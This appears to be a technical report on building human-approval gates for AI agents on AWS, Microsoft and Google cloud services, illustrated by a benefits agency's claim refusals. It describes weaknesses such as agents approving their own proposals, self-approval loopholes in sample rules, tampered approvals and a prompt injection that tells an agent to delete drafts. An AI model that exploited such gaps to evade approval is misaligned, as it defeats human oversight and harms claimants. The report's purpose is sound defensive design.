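AWS's example of an inline function is `approve_purchase`, a tool that requests human approval. If a different tool makes the purchase, the agent could call it without requesting approval first. The agency should therefore make `refuse_claim` itself the inline function, so that only the agency's own code can send a refusal. It should also restrict the agent's other tools, because by default the harness includes a shell, which runs system commands.

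### The Step Functions callback

AWS Step Functions is an established workflow engine, and its callback is the best fit for a separate reviewer. For example, when an agent proposes refusing a claim, the workflow reaches its approval step, issues a task token that identifies that particular wait, and pauses. AWS suggests sending the token to an approval application through a message queue, an email or a web endpoint. The caseworker reads the case there and decides. The application then returns the token with `SendTaskSuccess` or `SendTaskFailure`, and the workflow continues accordingly.

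The customer builds the approval application and decides who may use it. Step Functions can check that the software returning a token has permission to do so, but it can't check whether the caseworker knows benefits law. The agent must not have access to the tokens and credentials, or it could approve its own proposals.

It may be better to return a caseworker's rejection as a success with the answer "reject", so that the failure signal indicates only technical faults.

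A standard workflow can run for up to a year, so it can wait over a weekend for approval. The customer sets a time limit on the approval step and specifies what happens if it expires. AWS suggests notifying a second reviewer, escalating to management or falling back to a safe outcome, which usually means blocking the action. It warns that without a time limit and an escalation path, the agent may stall indefinitely. If no one reviews a proposed refusal within one working day, the agency could pass it to another caseworker and leave the claim open in the meantime.

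The agent must pass its proposal to the workflow and leave any refusal to a later step. AWS has made this easier by connecting Step Functions to the AgentCore harness, so a workflow can run the agent as one step and put human approval after it. Teams that prefer to write the process in ordinary code can use Lambda durable functions, which AWS announced at re:Invent 2025. AWS's *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* describes their wait-and-resume feature as similar to what Step Functions offers.

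### Asynchronous tasks in AgentCore Runtime

AgentCore Runtime, which is generally available, hosts agents that customers write themselves. Its asynchronous tasks keep an agent's session alive during slow work. The agent registers a task, tells the user that work has started and marks the task complete later. Until then, the agent's health check returns `HealthyBusy`.

AWS warns that Runtime ends the session after 15 minutes if the code that waits for a reviewer also blocks the health check. A developer who tests the gate by approving a request within a minute would miss this fault, because it appears only when the reviewer takes longer to respond, such as when a caseworker is at lunch.

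AWS describes these tasks as lasting minutes or hours and suggests them for collecting approvals from several reviewers. They do not include an approval screen or a list of authorised people. The time limit usually comes from Step Functions too, because the task is typically waiting for a callback. The agency has little reason to keep an agent running all weekend for one answer, since the agent can finish after proposing the refusal and the workflow can handle the remaining steps.

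### Rules that allow or deny a call

AgentCore Policy checks tool calls at a gateway, outside the agent's code. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the feature's full release on 3 March. Customers write rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language from AWS, or describe them in English for conversion into Cedar. Each rule permits or forbids a call. The gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a forbid rule overrides every permit rule. Policy has a test mode, `LOG_ONLY`, which records what the rules would have done but blocks nothing, so the agency must make sure its live gateway enforces the rules.

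Policy returns its decision immediately. It has no approval screen, reviewer or waiting period, so other software must turn a denial into a request for approval. AWS's *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* proposes combining Policy with such software for US state offices that handle food assistance under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). States face financial sanctions if their SNAP error rates exceed 6%.

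AWS recommends having a caseworker approve every determination at first. Once the agent has proved accurate on routine cases, it may approve those on its own, while denials, unusual cases and low-confidence cases still go to people. The sample rules permit the agent to approve a SNAP renewal if income hasn't changed and the model's confidence is at least 0.92, and forbid it if income has changed.

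| Renewal | Rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income unchanged, confidence 0.95 | Permit | Allow |
| Income unchanged, confidence 0.85 | None | Deny by default |
| Income changed, confidence 0.95 | Forbid | Deny |

The forbid rule only blocks the call. AWS writes that it "forces the case to a human reviewer", but the case reaches a reviewer only if the customer's software sends it there. At the agency, if the agent called `refuse_claim`, the gateway would deny the call, and the code around the model would have to recognise the denial, store the call and start a Step Functions workflow. After a caseworker approved, the workflow could send the refusal under its own identity, since a rule can forbid the agent without forbidding the workflow. Leaving the handover to the model would be risky, because it might try again with different arguments or stop processing the claim.

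The agency could give the agent a `propose_refusal` tool that starts the approval workflow, and never permit it to call `refuse_claim`. Proposals would then go straight to a caseworker, so the agency would not need to catch denials from the gateway. The gateway rule would still block the agent if it tried to refuse a claim directly. This design seems better because a failure in the handover would leave the claim open.

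The confidence threshold in the sample is a weakness. AWS security guidance warns against classifying risk with a model that has read the same untrusted content as the request. A forged payslip that misleads the agent about a claimant's income could also make the agent more confident. The agency should base its rules on facts from the case system, such as a recorded change in income, and use the model's confidence at most as a reason for extra review.

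### Lambda interceptors

An interceptor can start the approval itself. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS blog, describes interceptors that run code at the gateway before or after each tool call. The customer has to write this code, which runs on Lambda, AWS's service for running small pieces of code on demand. In the claims design, AWS calls interceptors a pattern "you implement yourself" and gives the example of escalating a proposed denial to a supervisor if the household has children under five.

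An interceptor can store the call, start a workflow and tell the agent that the request is pending. It shouldn't hold the call open while a caseworker reads the file, because the connection would probably time out. The workflow handles the long wait and the deadline, but the customer still supplies the screen and the reviewers. The agency should also test what happens if its interceptor crashes, since letting calls through without approval would be worse than a visible outage.

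### Rules that require an earlier approval

By August 2026 AWS had added temporal policies, which take account of earlier tool calls in the same session. Customers write them in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives an example in which the gateway allows a share sale only if an `ApproveSale` call for the same stock and number of shares returned `approved: true` within the previous hour. The agency could require the claim number and the reason for refusal to match.

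Such a rule can also limit an approval to one use. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example in which the gateway allows a money transfer only if no other transfer has completed since the latest approval. The "approval" in that example is a call that looks up an account balance, which involves no person. The gateway can establish that a tool call took place, but the customer has to ensure that the call reflects a person's decision.

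HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), another repost from AWS, describes a private bank where trades above $25,000 need an adviser's approval and each approval covers one trade. The sample rule checks for a completed `approve_trade` call whose input contains the status "approved", so an agent that can make that call can approve its own trade. The rule also doesn't check the trade's amount or security against the approval, so approval of one trade would cover a larger trade in a different security.

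An approval that a caseworker gives under their own login wouldn't appear in the agent's session, because AgentCore identifies a session by the user's identity as well as the session ID. The agency could give the agent a `check_approval` tool that looks up the caseworker's decision in the agency's database. The rule would then rely on the tool's output, which the agent can't write.

A temporal policy denies a call until it finds an approval, but it doesn't hold the call or notify anyone. It can look back at most 24 hours, which is enough if the refusal follows soon after the caseworker's decision, even if that decision took a week. Changing the temporal policies ends open sessions, and any approvals recorded in them no longer count. The single-use rule checks for a completed transfer, but AWS notes that the gateway records completion shortly after the call ends, so two transfers in quick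 succession might share one approval. The agency should test for this.

Temporal policies work in Frankfurt, Ireland, Paris, Spain and Stockholm, but not in Milan, so an agency that has to keep its data in Italy couldn't use them.

### Whether AWS has added an "ask a person" result

AgentCore Policy can permit or forbid a call, but it doesn't appear to have a third result that sends the call to a person. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, which already covers temporal policies, still describes a permit-and-forbid model.

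AWS has published sample code for approval gates. Maintainers of its samples repository merged the code, *feat: Cedar HITL approval gates for agent tool use* (scoropeza, 2026), in May 2026. Developers can mark a Cedar rule as "soft". When a tool call matches a soft rule, the result is `require-approval`, and the agent pauses until the user decides through a web interface or the command line. A customer could adapt this code, but would have to maintain it and add a way for someone other than the user to review calls.

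On 1 December 2026, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service for governing AI agents. *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that the service turns a company's written policies into fixed rules and finds gaps and conflicts between them. Greenlight blocks tool calls that break the rules, according to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026). *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the service as a way to reduce the time agents spend waiting for people.

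It is unclear whether Greenlight can also refer a call to a reviewer, so a buyer who needs that would need to ask AWS. Greenlight uses mathematical proof to show that an agent will stay within its rules. Such a proof could establish that the agency's agent never pays above a set limit, but someone still has to look at the refusal because the proof couldn't establish that the agent had read a claimant's income correctly.

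### The human-in-the-loop handler in Strands

Strands Agents is AWS's open-source framework for developers who write their own agents. Its released version includes a handler that pauses before a tool call and requests approval. *I tried out the Human in the Loop handler for Strands Agents* (Jinno, 2026) describes a July test of the handler with a tool that simulated deleting files.

The handler can ask for approval on the command line, call a function the developer wrote (to send a Slack message, for example), or stop the agent and return the request to the application. It generates a basic prompt with the tool's name and arguments, but the customer has to build the screen for anything beyond the command line. In Jinno's web version, an approval consisted of the request's identifier and the word "yes". The message didn't identify the approver, so the application would have to check who was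 logged in and whether they had authority to approve the request.

A pause for approval can survive a restart if the developer stores the agent's state. Jinno stopped an agent while it was waiting, rebuilt it from AgentCore Memory under the same session ID, and approved the original request, after which the tool ran. The storage determines how long the agent can wait. The developer has to set a deadline in the application and specify what happens if nobody answers.

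Developers can exempt harmless tools from approval. They can also turn on a "trust" option, which lets one answer approve every later call to the same tool in that session. In Jinno's test, this trust also survived a restart, and the agent ran the deletion tool again without asking for approval. Jinno advises making such permissions expire and allowing them to be revoked. Developers can also mark a tool so that it always needs approval, and the agency should do this for `refuse_claim`. Because the handler runs inside the agent's own process, the agency should keep a gateway rule as a backup.

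### AWS's advice on designing the gate

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* divides actions by risk into those the agent may take alone, those it may take while notifying an operator, and those that need approval. AWS tells customers to encode these levels as Cedar rules. Cedar can only allow or deny an action, so customers have to add the notification and approval steps separately.

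Like Singapore's framework, AWS's security guidance lists external communications among the actions that need stricter approval, but warns against sending every action to reviewers. It allows standing approvals for routine operations if they are narrow and revocable, but not blanket approval of a whole type of action. For example, the agency could approve one fixed letter requesting a payslip and let the agent reuse it.

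When a request goes to a person, AWS recommends storing the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the data sources and the likely consequences before notifying the reviewer. The reviewer should open this material in the same authenticated application where they make the decision. Temporary links are a fallback for reviewers who work by email, but anyone who obtains one can use it until it expires, so the agency would do better to require a login for benefit files.

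AWS expects customers to remove checkpoints over time. In its conference session, it suggested removing them when an agent's results stay above a confidence threshold, its production record is good and people correct it less often. That is reasonable for document requests. For refusals, a good record wouldn't release the agency from its duties under Article 22 of the GDPR, and fewer corrections may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping.

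### AWS services against the nine requirements

In this table, "supplied" means an AWS service does the job once the customer uses it. "Available through configuration" means the customer must also write rules or settings, and "left to the customer" means the customer must build software or organise people.

| Requirement | Status on AWS | What the agency would use or add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every covered action stops before it takes effect | Available through configuration | Policy at the gateway, with no other route from the agent to the benefits system |
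| 2. The pause is durable | Supplied | The Step Functions callback |
| 3. The request reaches a competent, authorised reviewer | Left to the customer | A list of authorised caseworkers, a queue and login checks |
| 4. The reviewer sees enough to judge | Left to the customer | An approval screen with the file, the evidence and the rule |
| 5. The reviewer can refuse, change or stop | Left to the customer | Controls on the screen, and workflow branches that carry out each answer |
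| 6. Approval covers only the exact action shown | Available through configuration | A workflow that runs the stored call, or a temporal policy that matches its details |
| 7. Silence leads to a safe outcome | Available through configuration | A time limit in Step Functions that passes the claim to another caseworker |
| 8. The decision is recorded | Available through configuration, except for the reviewer's identity and reason | Step Functions and gateway logs, plus the approval application's own log |
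| 9. The quality of review is checked | Left to the customer | Regular re-examination of a sample of approved refusals |

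## What Microsoft and Google provide

Microsoft comes closer than AWS to selling a complete approval gate. Its office automation product, Power Automate, can send a request to a named person, show it on a ready-made form and wait up to 30 days for an answer. Microsoft's newer tools for building agents can pause a tool call, but the customer has to supply the reviewer and the approval screen, much as with AWS. Google has a workflow engine that can wait for a person, and its agent framework has a confirmation feature that Google labels experimental. Google has also released a preview in which a second language model blocks unsuitable tool calls without involving a person.

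### The approval setting in Foundry Agent Service

Microsoft Foundry is a platform for building AI applications, and its Agent Service runs agents for the customer. These agents can use tools through MCP. The benefits agency could, for example, put `refuse_claim` on its own MCP server. Microsoft's *Connect agents to Model Context Protocol servers* describes a setting, `require_approval`, that controls which calls to that server need approval. The default is `always`. The customer can change it to `never`, list the tools that need approval, or list the tools that don't.

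When the agent calls a tool that needs approval, Foundry holds the call and returns an `mcp_approval_request` to the customer's application. The request contains an identifier, the server's label, the tool's name and the arguments. The application gets a decision and sends back an `mcp_approval_response` with the same identifier and either true or false. It must also send the identifier of the earlier response, so that Foundry continues from the right place. If either identifier is wrong, the agent may never continue.

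The caseworker's answer contains no arguments, so an approval for claim 1042 can't contain a different claim number. For the same reason, a caseworker who sees that a payment is 50 euros too high can't correct it. They have to reject the call and have the agent propose a new one.

Foundry stores the conversation, but the customer's application has to record who may approve, whom it asked and who answered, because the response doesn't identify the approver. Microsoft tells developers to "implement your own approval UX and policy" (UX means the screen and the steps around it). Its guide describes the approver as a developer, which makes sense for someone testing an agent, but the agency would have to send the request to a caseworker.

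Foundry enforces the approval setting outside the model, so a malicious document can't make the agent skip approval. But the setting is part of the agent's definition, so anyone who can edit the definition can turn approval off. Microsoft's sample commands for creating an agent over the web interface set it to `never`, so a developer who copied them unchanged would have no approval gate.

An agent can use every tool on an MCP server unless the customer restricts it to certain ones, and Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that trusted MCP servers can silently add new tools. If the server gained a `close_claim` tool, an agent with only `refuse_claim` on its approval list might be able to close a claim without approval. The agency would do better to list the few tools that don't need approval and specify exactly which tools the agent may use.

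Foundry times out non-streaming tool calls after 100 seconds, so making `refuse_claim` wait inside the MCP server for a caseworker's decision would usually fail. The approval setting avoids this because the call doesn't start until the caseworker answers. The agency should still check how long Foundry keeps an unanswered request before leaving one over a weekend.

The `require_approval` setting applies to MCP tools. Foundry Toolboxes, which are in preview, can put other tools, such as web search and code execution, behind a single MCP address. The setting should then apply to those tools too, though the agency should test this.

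### Approval-required functions in Agent Framework

Agent Framework is Microsoft's open-source library for writing agents. Developers mark each function that needs approval, using `approval_mode="always_require"` in Python or the `ApprovalRequiredAIFunction` wrapper in .NET. When the model calls a marked function, the agent's run ends with an approval request containing the function's name and arguments. Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals* explains that the calling program must then get an answer from a person and pass it back in a new run.

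No program has to stay running while a caseworker reads the file, but the developer has to save the agent's session in permanent storage, or a restart could erase the request. Microsoft also shows a version without a session, in which the application sends back the original question, the approval request and the caseworker's answer together. One run can produce several requests, so the application has to check for more after each run until a person has decided on all of them.

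Showing the request on a web page takes more code. Microsoft's *Human-in-the-Loop with AG-UI* uses AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces. The developer writes server code to turn the approval request into an AG-UI message, and client code to turn it back. The answer must also be converted to an AG-UI message in the client and back on the server. The .NET sample also switches off a compiler warning that the approval type is "for evaluation purposes only", so the type is likely to change.

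In that sample, the server rebuilds the function call from messages that the client sends back, so a tampered client could probably change the claim number after the caseworker approves the call. The agency should run its own stored copy of the call and accept only the decision from the client.

The approval rule sits inside the agent's code, where a developer can remove it by editing one line.

### The approval switch in Copilot Studio

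Copilot Studio is for people who build agents with little or no code, whom Microsoft calls makers. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) describes a switch that makers can turn on for individual tools. When the agent calls one of those tools, the call pauses and a person can approve it, approve it for the session or deny it. The switch works regardless of the agent's instructions.

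The entry, dated 1 September 2026, listed the switch as "in development", with general release planned for that month. It is unclear whether Microsoft met that date. Customers should check that the switch appears in their account and test it there before designing a process around it.

Even if the switch has shipped, it provides end-user confirmation more than independent review. The request appears in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot, so a caseworker who runs the agent in Teams would be asked to approve the refusal they had just requested. An agent that starts when a new file arrives may have no conversation in which to show the request. The "Approve for the session" option has the same weakness as the trust option in AWS's Strands.

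Copilot Studio agents can get approval from someone else by starting a flow, which is a series of automated steps. A flow has to reply to the agent within 100 seconds, and few caseworkers will read a file that quickly, so the maker should put the approval step after the reply. The flow replies that the agency has received the proposal, and the agent moves on to the next claim. The flow then waits for the caseworker's decision and either sends the refusal or leaves the claim open. This works like the `propose_refusal` tool suggested for AWS, and it suits the agency better than the switch.

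Flows in Copilot Studio can also include approval stages in which an AI model decides based on written instructions. An audit log might show such a stage as an approval, so the agency should have a person decide at least one stage of every refusal.

### Power Automate and Logic Apps

Organisations were using Microsoft's Power Automate to approve expense claims and holiday requests long before they had AI agents. Its approval action does much of what AWS leaves to the customer. The person who builds the workflow names the approvers, writes the request and chooses whether one answer is enough or everyone must agree. Approvers can answer by email, in Teams or on Power Automate's approvals page, and can add a comment.

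The maker can also replace "Approve" and "Reject" with other responses. At the agency, these might be "Refuse the claim", "Ask for a document" and "Keep the claim open", each leading to a different branch of the flow. Specific labels help because a caseworker who sees "Reject" next to a proposed refusal may not know whether the button rejects the claim or the agent's proposal.

Power Automate stores approval requests and answers in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, and passes the responder's name, answer and comments to the flow. The approval rule is in the flow, outside the agent's code. As on AWS, the agent should have no credentials of its own for sending refusals.

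A flow can run for at most 30 days, including waiting time. That is plenty of time for a refusal if the agency sets its one-working-day deadline on the approval step.

The approval form shows only the text, links and attachments the flow puts in it, so the person who builds the flow has to add the payslip and the income rule. An approver may be able to reassign a request to a colleague unless the builder turns that off. With 100 refusals a day, the agency would probably outgrow a general approvals inbox and want a dedicated queue.

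Azure Logic Apps offers similar workflows to developers. It can email someone a set of options and wait for a choice, or create a callback address and pause until other software calls that address. A stateful workflow is the better choice for approvals because it saves its progress in storage and can run for up to 90 days by default. A stateless workflow keeps its progress in memory and suits jobs that finish within minutes.

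The callback address contains its own credential, so anyone who obtains it can resume the workflow. The agency should keep the address on the server behind its approval screen. An emailed approval is weaker evidence of who decided than a login, particularly if several people share a mailbox.

### Waiting for an event in Durable Functions

Durable Functions lets developers write a long-running process as ordinary code on Azure. The process can stop at a line that waits for an external event, such as `CaseworkerDecision`. When the caseworker decides, the approval application sends that event with the waiting process's identifier. Durable Functions saves the process's history in storage, so the computer that started the process doesn't have to stay on. When the event arrives, Durable Functions replays the history to restore the process and continues from the line where it stopped.

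The external event wait in Azure Durable Functions is the nearest Microsoft equivalent of the Step Functions callback on AWS. It waits indefinitely unless the developer sets a time limit, usually by starting a timer alongside it and acting on whichever finishes first.

The event can carry any data the developer chooses, including a corrected amount, the caseworker's identity and a written reason. Durable Functions doesn't check this data. It accepts an event from any software with the right access, so the agent must not have that access. The same event can arrive twice after a crash, so the developer should give each decision its own identifier to let the process ignore duplicates.

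Durable Functions has no screen or list of reviewers. It suits an agency that already has a case management system and wants caseworkers to approve or reject actions there. An agency without such a system would get a working gate sooner with Power Automate.

### Tool confirmation in Google's Agent Development Kit

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source framework for writing agents. ADK's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* describes two kinds of confirmation. The simpler one is a yes/no answer, which developers can turn on in Python, Go or Java with a single setting. In Python and Go, they can also supply a function that determines from the arguments whether confirmation is needed. In Google's example, an agent needs confirmation only for reimbursements above 1,000 dollars.

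The other kind collects structured data. The tool sends a message explaining what it needs, along with a template for the answer. In Google's example, a manager can approve fewer days off than an employee requested. The template starts with zero approved days, and the tool never grants more than the number requested. AWS's leave example left that check to the application.

A developer who adapts these samples needs to check how they handle confirmations. In the TypeScript version of the reimbursement tool, an amount above 1,000 dollars produces a message that it needs a manager's approval. After any confirmation, the tool reports the payment as "approved by manager", but the code never checks who confirmed, so an employee could create a record of an approval that no manager gave. The tool also has no separate branch for a "no", so it would apparently ask again.

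An application can collect the answer to a confirmation request outside the chat, by email or in another program, and send it to ADK's web interface with the request's identifier. According to the documentation, either a person or a "supervising system" can answer. If the agent uses ADK's resume feature, the answer must also include the identifier of the run that produced the request. Without that identifier, ADK starts a new run with the confirmation instead of continuing the old one.

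Seroter (2026), in *How to force your custom agent to stop and seek human approval*, tried both yes/no and structured confirmation with an agent that writes software tutorials and needs approval to publish them. For yes/no confirmation, ADK's built-in web page displayed a text box that accepted only the code `{"confirmed": true}`. For structured confirmation, nothing typed into the box made the agent proceed, and getting it to work would have required a lot of extra code. Both kinds worked when Seroter sent the answers directly to the web interface. The built-in page is a tool for developers, so the agency couldn't give it to caseworkers.

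Seroter's structured template also started with the status "approved", which the reviewer had to change if they disagreed. An application that returned the template unchanged would have published the tutorial. Google's starting value of zero days is a better model, and a template for benefit refusals should start with "not approved".

Google labels the whole feature experimental. The two known limitations listed in its documentation in 2025 were that confirmation didn't support ADK's database session store or Google's managed one. If that is still true, the agency can't rely on either of these obvious places to keep a pending request through a restart. The agency should check the current list and then test by restarting the agent while a request is waiting.

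In Google's ADK, the approval rule is in the agent's code, as in Microsoft's Agent Framework. ADK confirmation is therefore reasonable for someone checking their own agent's work. For refusals, the agency would need a more stable way to wait for an answer and a separate way to establish who gave it.

### Callbacks in Google Cloud Workflows

Google Cloud Workflows can make an AI action wait for human approval. A workflow creates a callback address, passes it to the approval application and pauses. When the caseworker decides, the application calls the address with the answer and the workflow continues. Google stores the state of the workflow, which can run for up to a year. The caller has to authenticate with a Google Cloud account that has permission to send callbacks.

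By default, the workflow waits 12 hours for a callback and then raises an error. That is too short for an agency that works office hours. A refusal proposed at six on Friday evening would time out at six on Saturday morning, before any caseworker had seen it. The developer should set a longer limit and catch the error, so that a timeout passes the claim to another caseworker and leaves it open.

The approval rule is in the order of the workflow's steps, outside the agent's code. Google Workflows doesn't include an approval screen. The application has to check the caseworker's login and authority before it sends the callback from its own account, because the callback identifies only that account to Workflows.

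Google Cloud also sells Application Integration, a product for connecting business systems. Its ready-made approval task suspends a process and emails the people the customer has named. Application Integration is closer to Power Automate than Workflows is, and an agency on Google Cloud could try it before building a notification system. Approvers would still need a better view of the case than an email provides.

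### Agent Gateway and blocking by a second model

*Deploying agents safely in your enterprise* (Thota and Calder, 2026) presents Agent Gateway as one of Google's security controls for company agents, enforcing rules on an agent's actions from outside the agent. Google announced it on 24 November 2026 alongside products that are generally available, but it isn't clear whether Agent Gateway is. There is also no sign that it can hold an agent's call for a caseworker to approve. The agency should use it to block calls outright and handle approvals in a workflow.

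One kind of rule Google can enforce there is a semantic governance policy, which uses a language model as a judge. *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the preview, in which the judge compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and with company rules written in plain language. If the call fails either check, Google replaces the agent model's response with a denial message, and the call never runs. The verdict and the judge's reasons go into a log.

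Google's example is a finance team's agent that can read files, send email and delete drafts. The company's one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows the agent to email the results to the company's controller but blocks an email to an outside investor. The agent then reads a document containing hidden instructions to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user didn't ask for it and no policy allows it.

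A fixed rule would handle that last case poorly, because the same deletion might be fine if the user had requested it. The judge can take the conversation into account, and it works in seconds at any hour. It might also prevent a forged document from leading the agency's agent to pay a stranger.

But the judge can only allow or deny a call. It doesn't refer doubtful cases to anyone, and no person is responsible for its decision. If the agent mistakes a claimant's annual income for monthly income and proposes a refusal, the call could pass both checks, because the agent is doing what the agency asked and the rules require refusing people with high incomes. A caseworker who opened the payslip would see the mistake, but the judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, and isn't required to look for evidence that the agent missed.

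If one model proposes a refusal and another approves it, the decision is still solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act's requirements for competence, training and authority apply to people, so a model can't meet them.

In the announcement Pogorelec quotes, Google says that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. It advises customers to keep their other controls and to try the policies in a dry run, reviewing the verdicts before enforcing them. The agent's instructions must include any facts a rule depends on, such as the date of an earnings release. The policies complement legal and compliance reviews and don't replace them.

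Google also doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece while the model is still generating them. An agency that wanted this protection would have to turn streaming off and check that no developer had turned it back on to make the agent seem faster.

Wrong denials matter as much as wrong approvals in a benefits system. If the judge mistakenly blocked 1% of the agency's 500 daily payments, five claimants a day would go without money until someone noticed. The agency would need an alert for each denial and a caseworker to follow it up. The agency couldn't recover the blocked call from the agent, because the denial message replaces the call before it reaches the agent's code.

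The judge's verdicts vary, so the agency should keep refusals behind a fixed permission. It could then use semantic policies to check what else the agent does, such as whom it emails.

### Confirmations in the Workspace MCP servers

Google also made its MCP servers for Workspace generally available on 24 November 2026, after a public preview that Google (2026) announced in May. The servers let agents use Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks. Google's *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (2026) describes them as having "built-in user confirmations, audit logging, and admin controls".

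The announcement doesn't specify which actions need confirmation. This matters because, according to *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Smith, 2026), some of the servers' tools only search or read, while others send chat messages, delete calendar events and edit documents. Smith reported on 26 November that only approved partners could use the Gmail server to send, reply to or forward email. The next day, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that Google had added sending, replying and forwarding to the server's documentation. An agency that plans to write to claimants through Gmail should check whether its account has these tools and whether each one requires confirmation.

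The title of Google's developer guide *Handle user approvals with form elicitation* suggests that the confirmations use elicitation, a part of MCP that lets a server ask the user for information through the program they are using, for example by showing a form. If so, the server decides when to ask, separately from the agent's code, but the customer's program shows the question and returns the answer. The gate then depends on that program to show the form to a person and not fill it in automatically. The request would probably last only as long as the connection, so it wouldn't suit a decision that could take days.

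These confirmations come from the user. They might catch a letter addressed to the wrong person, but they don't involve a separate reviewer.

From 1 February 2027, according to Smith, Google's new terms will require AI agents, and any tools they drive, to reach Workspace through the servers. Agents that call Google's older interfaces directly will get lower usage limits and will breach the terms. Programs without AI can carry on as before.

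With an approval gate, it can be unclear whether Google would treat an email as sent by an agent. Suppose the agent drafts a refusal letter, a caseworker approves it, and a simple workflow sends it through the older Gmail interface. The workflow contains no AI, but the agent wrote the letter and started the process. Google's definitions are broad, and its terms forbid disguising an agent to avoid them. The agency should ask Google how it classifies such a workflow, or have the workflow send the letter through the MCP server after approval.

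The servers come with other protections, but these don't require a person to approve an agent's actions. Google lets customers set minimum security filters for MCP traffic across a project through Model Armor, its content screening service. Google Cloud also advises customers to deny agents access to tools that can change production systems.

### Microsoft and Google against the nine requirements

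The statuses mean the same as in the AWS table. Each row gives the status of the company's most suitable product for that requirement, so the agency would have to combine several products to get the coverage shown.

**Microsoft**

| Requirement | Status | What the agency would use or add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every covered action stops before it takes effect | Available through configuration | A flow that alone has permission to send refusals, or `require_approval` on an MCP tool with no other route to the benefits system |
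| 2. The pause is durable | Supplied | Power Automate for up to 30 days, or Durable Functions for longer |
| 3. The request reaches a competent, authorised reviewer | Available through configuration | Named approvers in Power Automate, from a list of qualified caseworkers that the agency maintains |
| 4. The reviewer sees enough to judge | Left to the customer | A case view with the file, the evidence and the rule, linked from the approval form |
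| 5. The reviewer can refuse, change or stop | Available through configuration | Custom responses in Power Automate with a branch for each, plus a separate way to halt the agent |
| 6. Approval covers only the exact action shown | Available through configuration | A flow that runs the stored proposal, or Foundry's request identifier for MCP calls |
| 7. Silence leads to a safe outcome | Available through configuration | A time limit that passes the claim to another caseworker |
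| 8. The decision is recorded | Available through configuration | Power Automate's record of the responder and comments, plus a log of what the benefits system then did |
| 9. The quality of review is checked | Left to the customer | Regular re-examination of a sample of approved refusals |

**Google**

| Requirement | Status | What the agency would use or add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Every covered action stops before it takes effect | Available through configuration | A workflow that alone has permission to send refusals |
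| 2. The pause is durable | Supplied | The Google Cloud Workflows callback, with a limit longer than the default 12 hours |
| 3. The request reaches a competent, authorised reviewer | Left to the customer with Workflows | A list of authorised caseworkers, a queue and login checks; Application Integration can email named approvers |
| 4. The reviewer sees enough to judge | Left to the customer | An approval screen with the file, the evidence and the rule |
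| 5. The reviewer can refuse, change or stop | Left to the customer | Controls on the screen, and workflow branches that carry out each answer |
| 6. Approval covers only the exact action shown | Available through configuration | A workflow that stores the proposal and runs it unchanged |
| 7. Silence leads to a safe outcome | Available through configuration | A branch for the timeout error that passes the claim to another caseworker |
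| 8. The decision is recorded | Available through configuration, except for the reviewer's identity and reason | Workflow logs, plus the approval application's own log |
| 9. The quality of review is checked | Left to the customer | Regular re-examination of a sample of approved refusals |

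## Deciding which actions must wait for a person

Amazon, Microsoft and Google leave customers to decide which actions need approval. The benefits agency can start by listing everything its agent can do. It then rates each action by how easily someone can undo it and how much harm it could cause. Based on that rating, the agency lets the agent act freely, lets it act while notifying a person, makes it wait for approval, or forbids the action. Of the 2,000 proposals a day, 220 wait for approval.

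### Listing what the agent can do

The list should come from the agent's actual tools and credentials, because documents about the agent may be wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose written policy specifies read-only access but whose credentials also allow writing.

One tool may need several entries. If `update_case` can both add a note and close a claim, the agency should list these as separate actions, or better, replace the tool with two narrower ones.

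Developers may label the tools that agents reach through MCP, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". According to a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool without labels counts as destructive and not read-only. The labels are only hints, and software shouldn't rely on them unless they come from a trusted server. The agency can use them to draft its list, but someone should check what each tool does.

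Actions that change what the agent can do later are easy to overlook. PegasusAI Studio, a platform for scientific computing, lets coding agents edit files in the user's project without asking, but it always requires approval for writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings (*PegasusAI Studio*, 2026). The agency's agent shouldn't have any tool that can edit the approval rules.

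### Rating reversibility and impact

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats reversibility as the most important test of how far to automate an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". But reversibility alone would give the agency some odd results. Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes and rate closing a case as "semi-reversible" but contacting a customer as "hard to reverse", so asking a claimant for a payslip would look riskier than closing the claim.

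The agency therefore has to rate impact too. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire for automated decisions that covers effects on people's rights, health and economic interests, how long a decision lasts and whether it is reversible. It assigns one of four impact levels, each with its own safeguards. The tool rates whole projects, but the same questions work for single actions. Answering them also makes the agency consider the claimant, because a caseworker can reverse a refusal in the database in seconds but can't undo an eviction that the refusal led to.

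| Action | Can someone undo it? | Impact if wrong | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file of the current claim | Nothing to undo | Low, if access stops at that claim | Runs freely |
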